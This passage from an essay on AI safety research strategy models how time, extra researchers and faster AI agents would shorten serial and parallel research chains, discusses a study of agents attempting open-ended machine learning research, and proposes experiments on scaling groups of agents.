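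Faster researchers would speed up AI development too, so the deadline would come sooner. If everything ran ten times as fast, a 25-year chain would take 2.5 years, but a deadline 26 years away would arrive in 2.6. Safety theory would gain an advantage only if something else held AI development back. Long training runs might, since thinking faster doesn't make them finish sooner. Faster thinking could therefore favour safety theory even though, on Yudkowsky's argument, extra people favour AI development. That would require having fast AI researchers well before the deadline and people using them for safety. An AI that can do all the research alone may already be dangerous.

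### Solving stated problems and finding new ones

So far, AI agents have done best on tasks with a fixed score, where a program can check each attempt. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite experiments in which agents outperformed human experts at tasks such as improving the training of small language models. To test agents on less well-defined work, they took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 of access to an AI model, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

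The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors judged both papers clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never made a major change of direction after that. The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach, and they left more than half of their model usage budget unspent.

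These were weaknesses in judgement, which extra copies wouldn't necessarily fix. But the study covered only two papers, and the graders, who had already chosen their own approach to the question, knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar results on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol. They plan to test newer models on more papers, so the result may not hold for long.

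The agents also started with a research question, so the study doesn't show whether they could have found one worth asking. The history of agent foundations includes both finding problems and solving them. Once Garrabrant had defined the Benford test, finding a program that passed it was a stated problem, and other people could check the proof. Deciding that the test was worth passing was a different task, as was noticing that an agent might trust its successors and never press the button. An AI that only solves stated problems could shorten the time between such discoveries, but people would still have to make them, and each would add a step to the chain if the next depended on it.

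Trammell proposes an experiment to measure how much extra copies of an AI agent help. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined task, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. They would measure each group's progress over a fixed period to find the group size at which additional agents start repeating work or getting in each other's way. They would also test whether better coordination tools raise that size. The design would have to separate these losses from the slowdown that groups of any size face as improvements get harder to find.

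This would give evidence about stated problems with a fixed score. To learn more about research like agent foundations, someone could combine it with the method of Kirgis and colleagues. A single agent, a group of ten and a group of a hundred would each receive the same unpublished theoretical question, and the people who had already answered it would grade the results.

### What years, people and speed would buy

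Suppose the deadline is 20 years away and 40 people are working on Soares's 1,000 person-years of research. In the long version, the four serial chunks take 25 years each. In the short version, people can divide all the work into 5-year chunks. The project would take 25 years in either case and miss the deadline by five years.

| Change | Result with the long chain | Result with the short chain |
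|---|---|---|
| Five extra years before the deadline | Finishes just in time | Finishes just in time |
| 100 people instead of 40 | Still takes 25 years and misses the deadline | Takes 10 years |
| A million AI copies at human speed | Still takes 25 years and misses the deadline | Takes 5 years |
| 40 researchers who work 2.5 times as fast | Takes 10 years | Takes 10 years |

With the short chain, hiring 2.5 times as many people has the same effect as making everyone 2.5 times as fast, but with the long chain, only more time or faster work helps.

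The model also offers a way to reconcile Soares's reason for starting early with Ord's reason for waiting. If the deadline is 26 years away, only the four people on the long chunks have to start now. The other 180 could wait until year 21, when they would know much more about the AI systems they were trying to make safe. But choosing the four questions is difficult because, as one of Soares's readers pointed out, researchers may need the results of parallel work to learn which questions to start early.
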